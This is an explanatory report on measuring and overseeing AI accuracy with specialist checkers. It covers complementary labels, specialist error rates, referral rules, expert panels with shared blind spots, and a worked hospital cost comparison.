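The method needs a question with a fixed list of K options, exactly one of which is right, and one specialist for each option. Suppose an AI system has to choose among four causes of breathlessness: heart failure, pneumonia, anaemia and a panic attack. A cardiologist, an infectious disease physician, a haematologist and a psychiatrist each assess one of these causes.

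1. For each patient, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random.
2. It asks only whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field. The cardiologist has to say whether this is heart failure, and nothing else.
3. If she says yes, the hospital records heart failure as the right answer. This is an ordinary label.
4. If she says no, the hospital records a complementary label, which means that heart failure is wrong but leaves open which option is right.
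5. Among the patients with a "no", the hospital counts how often the AI avoided the rejected option. This share is q.

The AI's accuracy, A, follows from q. When the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected option, because that option is wrong. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them, because the hospital picked the specialist at random. The AI then avoids the rejected option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together these give

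q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.90, A is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. The AI gave the rejected answer for 10% of these patients. Each specialist asked about only one of the three wrong options, so the true share of wrong answers is three times as large, or 30%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n complementary ones. In this example, matching 100 ordinary labels would take about 386 complementary ones. The hospital could ask fewer questions than that, because about a quarter of the answers would be "yes", and each "yes" is an ordinary label. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. By their formulas, about 225 questions would then be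 as informative as 100 ordinary labels.

If specialists really can answer yes or no about their own field, the hospital could measure one AI system with fewer questions by putting each case to the specialist whose field the AI has named. A "yes" would mean that the AI was right, so 100 of these questions would replace 225 put to randomly chosen specialists. This would also catch more errors. If the AI is wrong about 30 of 100 patients, asking the named specialist exposes all 30, while asking a random specialist exposes about 15. Random questions have two advantages, however. The hospital can reuse the answers to test other AI systems, and the cardiologist cannot guess from being asked that the AI has diagnosed heart failure. A hospital that asks the named specialist should mix in some random questions so that she cannot be sure what the AI has diagnosed.

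### Experiments with simulated specialists

In their finance test, Yin and colleagues had a language model choose a company's industry from 16 options, based on its financial report. In their medical test, it sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The table shows the accuracy they estimated from each kind of label, with the standard deviation of the estimate in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary labels only | Complementary labels only | Both combined |
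|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

Complementary labels alone worked well for the medical abstracts but poorly for the financial reports, although there were 15 of them for every ordinary label. With 16 options and an accuracy of about 20%, it takes about 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label. The method is therefore least efficient when there are many fields and the AI is often wrong. Combining the two kinds of label gave the most precise estimate in all three tests, but the improvement over ordinary labels alone was small for the financial reports.

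Another experiment used complementary labels for training. Two automated search programs designed workflows for an AI agent and used the agent's score on these labels to decide which designs were promising. The resulting workflows beat seven kinds of hand-designed workflow on graduate-level science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts. Yin and colleagues tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which slightly inflates the result. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the search would have done with ordinary labels.

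Yin and colleagues used simulated specialists rather than real cardiologists or financial analysts. They generated the labels from the benchmarks' own answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works and that the labels can guide a search, but they don't test whether real specialists know where their own field ends.

### When specialists misjudge their own field

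A cardiologist might say "not heart failure" about a patient who has it. Yin and colleagues mention biased and uncertain answers as a problem for later work but do not calculate their effect, so the derivation below is original to this report. Suppose specialists reject their own option 10% of the time when it is correct, and that these mistakes are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that the AI is right 70% of the time and that the hospital asks 400 questions with four options each.

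- In 300 questions, the specialist's option is wrong. All 300 specialists correctly say no, and the AI avoids the rejected option in 270 of these cases.
- In the other 100, the specialist's option is right, but ten specialists say no. The AI gave the correct answer in seven of these ten cases, so it avoids the rejected option in only three.

That makes 310 rejections, of which the AI avoided 273. The hospital calculates q = 273/310 = 0.881 and A = 3 × 0.881 − 2 = 0.64, instead of the true 0.70. In general, if specialists wrongly reject a correct option with probability e,

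q = (A + K − 2 + e(1 − A)) / (K − 1 + e)

A hospital that has measured e on cases with known answers can solve this equation for A and remove the bias.

Only ten of the 310 rejections, or 3.2%, were false. Real people make mistakes at about that rate even on easy material. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to pick one wrong, or complementary, label from four for everyday pictures. The workers picked the right label by mistake 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. For one set with ten classes, the rate was 3.93%, compared with 10% for random picking. An image classifier trained with one method was 61% accurate with idealised complementary labels and 38% accurate with the workers' labels. Wang and colleagues found that these mistakes were the main cause of such losses.

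A small share of false rejections lowers the estimate more when there are more options, because the formula multiplies it by K − 1. With ten options, a rate of 3.93% would lower the estimate for an AI that is 70% accurate to 46%. The workers also favoured certain labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile". Yin's procedure avoids that problem because the hospital, not the specialist, chooses which option to ask about.

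Specialists may be more prone to the opposite mistake, claiming a case that belongs to someone else. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) describes an experiment in which 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They thought of more diagnoses within their own field than outside it and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities.

If specialists say yes to 10% of wrong options, again independently of the AI's mistakes, the estimate from complementary labels stays at 0.70. But 30 of the 130 "yes" answers are false, and the AI agrees with only 73 of the 130, or 56%. The combined estimate falls to about 0.62. The hospital can detect some of the specialists' mistakes by asking two of them about the same patient. If only one option can be right, and the cardiologist says heart failure while the haematologist says anaemia, at least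 one of them is wrong.

All these mistakes make the AI look worse than it is, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Mistakes that specialists share with the AI are more dangerous because they make it look better than it is. Suppose a misleading detail makes the AI diagnose heart failure, and the same detail fools the cardiologist half the time. If specialists are fooled at the same rate across the 400 questions, they confirm 15 of the 30 errors in which the AI chose the specialist's own option. The estimate from complementary labels then rises to 0.84, although the true accuracy is 0.70. Specialists should therefore answer without seeing the AI's reasoning, although this won't help if the patient's records mislead them both.

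### Work that has no list of options

Many tasks don't come with a list of options where exactly one is right, but Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be put in this form. For example, when the cause of a software fault is unknown, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

Several parts of the clinic's no-show model could be wrong at once, which makes it harder to recast. The accuracy formula doesn't apply in that case, but the clinic can still divide the checking among its front-desk manager, the software engineer and a data scientist.

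The danger is that specialists will miss an error that can only be noticed by combining what two of them know. The engineer may know that staff fill in a field after the appointment but not that this matters, while the data scientist knows that it would matter but assumes the field is available beforehand. Each approves their own part, and neither notices the leakage. Somebody has to be responsible for checking how the parts fit together, for instance by asking the data scientist to list her assumptions about the data and giving that list to the engineer.

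### Who decides that a case needs referral

The simplest rule is to let the overseer refer whatever she doubts. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested how well people decide what to refer. Participants sorted 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects into classes, and some could hand pictures to an AI. In another arrangement, the AI handed pictures to people whenever its confidence score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

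| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who could hand pictures to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that handed pictures to people | 87% |

If every picture had gone to whichever of the two could classify it, accuracy would have been about 90%, so the AI's simple rule came close to the best possible result. People gained little from handing pictures over. They were less likely to hand over the easiest pictures, but among pictures that fewer than 70% of people could classify, difficulty made no difference to their decisions. In a second experiment, the researchers tested a good rule, which was to hand over any picture the person was not certain about. They explained the rule to some participants and enforced it automatically for others. Enforcement raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

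The participants were online workers looking at ordinary pictures, and the AI's scores were an unusually good guide to its accuracy. An AI that assigns high confidence to its wrong readings would refer the wrong cases. Still, the experiment suggests that a hospital should not leave referral entirely to the internist, even if she is willing to ask for help.

Studies of clinicians also suggest that confidence is least informative on difficult cases, where an overseer most needs it. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in their accuracy on easy cases but only 2% on difficult ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy only on easy cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants were right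 about one case 70% of the time and about another 35% of the time, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

Checkers' confidence is still worth recording, because low confidence is a good reason to refer a case. Fügener's participants were right about 87% of the pictures they kept and felt certain about, but only 43% of those they kept and felt least sure about. High confidence is not enough reason to keep a case, though. In a study of facial skin cancer, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, confident judgements were right only 76% to 80% of the time at every level of experience.

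A hospital could therefore refer a reading to the radiologist for any of the following reasons.

1. It belongs to a category that the internist has not shown she can judge. The radiologist draws up these categories in advance from the list of judgements and the results of the test with planted errors. For example, every film of a patient with sudden chest pain might go to her, however clear it looks to the internist.
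2. The internist's first answer differs from the AI's.
3. Either the internist or the AI has low confidence. The hospital should set the cut-off from their past results.
4. Chance selects it. The radiologist reads a small random share of the films that the internist confidently accepted, because this is the only way to find errors that neither the internist nor the AI suspected.

The internist should be free to refer other cases too, but not to overrule the first rule because a film looks easy.

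Software can also learn when to refer a case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes research on "learning to defer", in which a model considers how well a person performs when choosing whether to decide a case itself or pass it to that person. Such a model might learn from past cases that one internist is good at spotting fluid but poor at spotting escaped air. It needs enough cases with known answers, and its estimate of the person's accuracy can go out of date. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume a person's accuracy is constant, even though each case she receives adds to her fatigue. If the radiologist is sent 60 films a night, she may judge the last 20 less accurately.

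### When several adjacent experts help

If no radiologist is available, the hospital might ask several internists or other physicians. There is good evidence that groups can make up for a lack of specialist training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, analysed 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where physicians and medical students submit ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers pooled separate lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

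| Who diagnosed the specialty cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One specialist in the case's field | 66.3% |
| One person from outside the field | 63.9% |
| Two people from outside the field, pooled | 77.7% |
| Nine people from outside the field, pooled | 85.5% |

Counting three diagnoses helps groups, which have more ideas between them, but nine people still did about 20 points better than one over all the cases when only the top diagnosis counted. A more important limitation is that the specialists did barely better than the others, so the cases required little knowledge that outsiders lacked. The participants also worked without AI. If nine physicians all read the same wrong AI diagnosis first, their mistakes would probably be more alike.

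Where specialists have a clearer advantage, a group of non-experts needs more members to match them. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, single non-experts were right 58.6% of the time and single experts 68.4%. Pooling the answers of eight non-experts raised their accuracy to 68.5%, about the same as one expert.

The gain from a panel depends on whether its members miss different errors. The internist in the earlier worked example catches 40% of wrong readings and rejects 10% of correct ones. The following table shows the results when three such internists check every reading separately. In the third column, their mistakes are unrelated. In the fourth, they share a blind spot, so each catches 70% of one half of the errors but only 10% of the other half, the same rate at which she rejects correct readings.

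| Rule | Correct readings rejected | Errors caught, unrelated mistakes | Errors caught, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internist decides | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Reject if any of three objects | 27% | 78% | 62% |
| Reject if at least two of three object | 3% | 35% | 41% |

A majority vote reduces needless rejections but catches about as many errors as one internist, because most internists miss most of the errors. For a dangerous condition, one objection should be enough to send the reading to a radiologist. Even under that rule, the panel catches only 27% of the errors that internists can't see, compared with 97% of those they can, a serious failure hidden by the combined figure of 62% in the last column. The panel also rejects 27% of correct readings, so its objections to the errors internists can't see are no better than chance, and adding more internists won't change that.

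Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in judging whether an AI system is safe. Sound pieces of evidence can still lead to overconfidence if they rest on the same assumptions and people treat them as independent. A second and third internist add little to the first one's reading of a film if all three learned to read films the same way. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the system it checks may add even less.

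A hospital can use the lists of judgements to choose a better panel. If the internist cannot judge escaped air, the second reader should be someone who can, perhaps an emergency physician who often treats collapsed lungs. The hospital can then use the test with planted errors to count how many errors neither reader catches, which matters more than either person's score.

### Distance can make reviewers lenient

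Averaging removes random disagreement but not a bias that all the reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found such a bias in an experiment on research funding. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical scientists, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and the reviewers worked separately. The researchers measured the distance between each reviewer and proposal by comparing the proposal's standard subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications.

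Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. Scores rose steadily with distance, by about one point out of ten from the closest pairing to the most distant. Distant reviewers' scores were no more scattered than close reviewers' scores, so they do not appear to have been simply guessing. The closest experts' ranking differed from the ranking by all reviewers by an average of 32 places out of 150, although some of that gap reflects individual reviewers' quirks.

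Boudreau and colleagues think that experts close to a proposal's field notice more of its flaws, while everyone can see its merits. If so, a panel of distant reviewers would overlook the same flaws, and its average score would be too high however many reviewers it had.

However, nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the close experts may have been too harsh. In signal detection terms, the scores show that close and distant reviewers had different thresholds, but not that close reviewers had better discrimination. The researchers offer one piece of indirect evidence for better discrimination. When they removed some of the noise from the experts' rankings, these moved further from the wider group's, but only among the best proposals, where differences in quality are presumably subtle. The study included no lay reviewers, so it can't be used to test for a dip between novices and adjacent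 experts.

A study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, found the opposite bias. Committees favoured proposals that cited their members' work, but they also judged those proposals more accurately. The committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together. Whether closeness makes reviewers harsher or kinder may therefore depend on the procedure, so a hospital should measure each reviewer's threshold instead of assuming it. If a reviewer is known to be lenient, the hospital can lower the bar for referral, but no such adjustment will reveal flaws the reviewer missed.

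### A task expert on a sample or adjacent experts on everything

A hospital with a limited budget could pay internists to check every AI reading or radiologists to check some of them. In this invented example, the hospital has 1,000 readings a month, 50 of them wrong, and a check costs $25 from an internist and $50 from a radiologist. As before, internists catch 40% of errors, radiologists catch 70%, and both reject 10% of correct readings.

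Having internists check every reading is no better value than having radiologists check a random sample, once the cost of reviewing the internists' rejections is included. The internists cost $25,000 and catch 20 errors, but they also reject 95 correct readings. A radiologist has to look at all 115 rejections to find out which are justified, and that adds $5,750. For the full $30,750, radiologists could check 615 random readings and catch 21 or 22 errors. Without the review, the internists would be slightly better value, because they cost half as much per reading and catch more than half as many errors. Spending $25,000 on radiologists would pay for 500 checks, which would catch about 17 or 18 errors.

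Dividing the readings by type works much better if the hospital knows where to find the errors that internists can't see. Suppose these make up half of all errors, and all of them fall within 200 films that a simple rule can identify, such as those of patients with sudden chest pain.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Errors caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Internists check all 1,000, radiologists check the rejections | $30,750 | 20 |
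| Radiologists check a random 615 | $30,750 | 21 or 22 |
| Radiologists check the 200 identified films, internists check the other 800, radiologists check the rejections | $34,750 | 35 |

Spending $34,750 on random checks by radiologists would catch only about 24 errors. The third arrangement depends on the rule that selects the 200 films, though. If those films were no more likely than the rest to contain the errors that internists miss, the arrangement would catch about 23. Finding out which errors internists miss may therefore be a better use of time than extra checking.

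A small random sample serves mainly to keep the checking up to date. If internists check everything and a radiologist rereads 100 of the readings they accept each month, at a cost of $5,000, she will find only two or three errors, so the sample protects few patients directly. Over a year, however, she will collect nearly 30 real errors that got past both the AI and the internists. These will show whether the categories for automatic referral are still right, and they can replace planted errors that the internists have learned to recognise.
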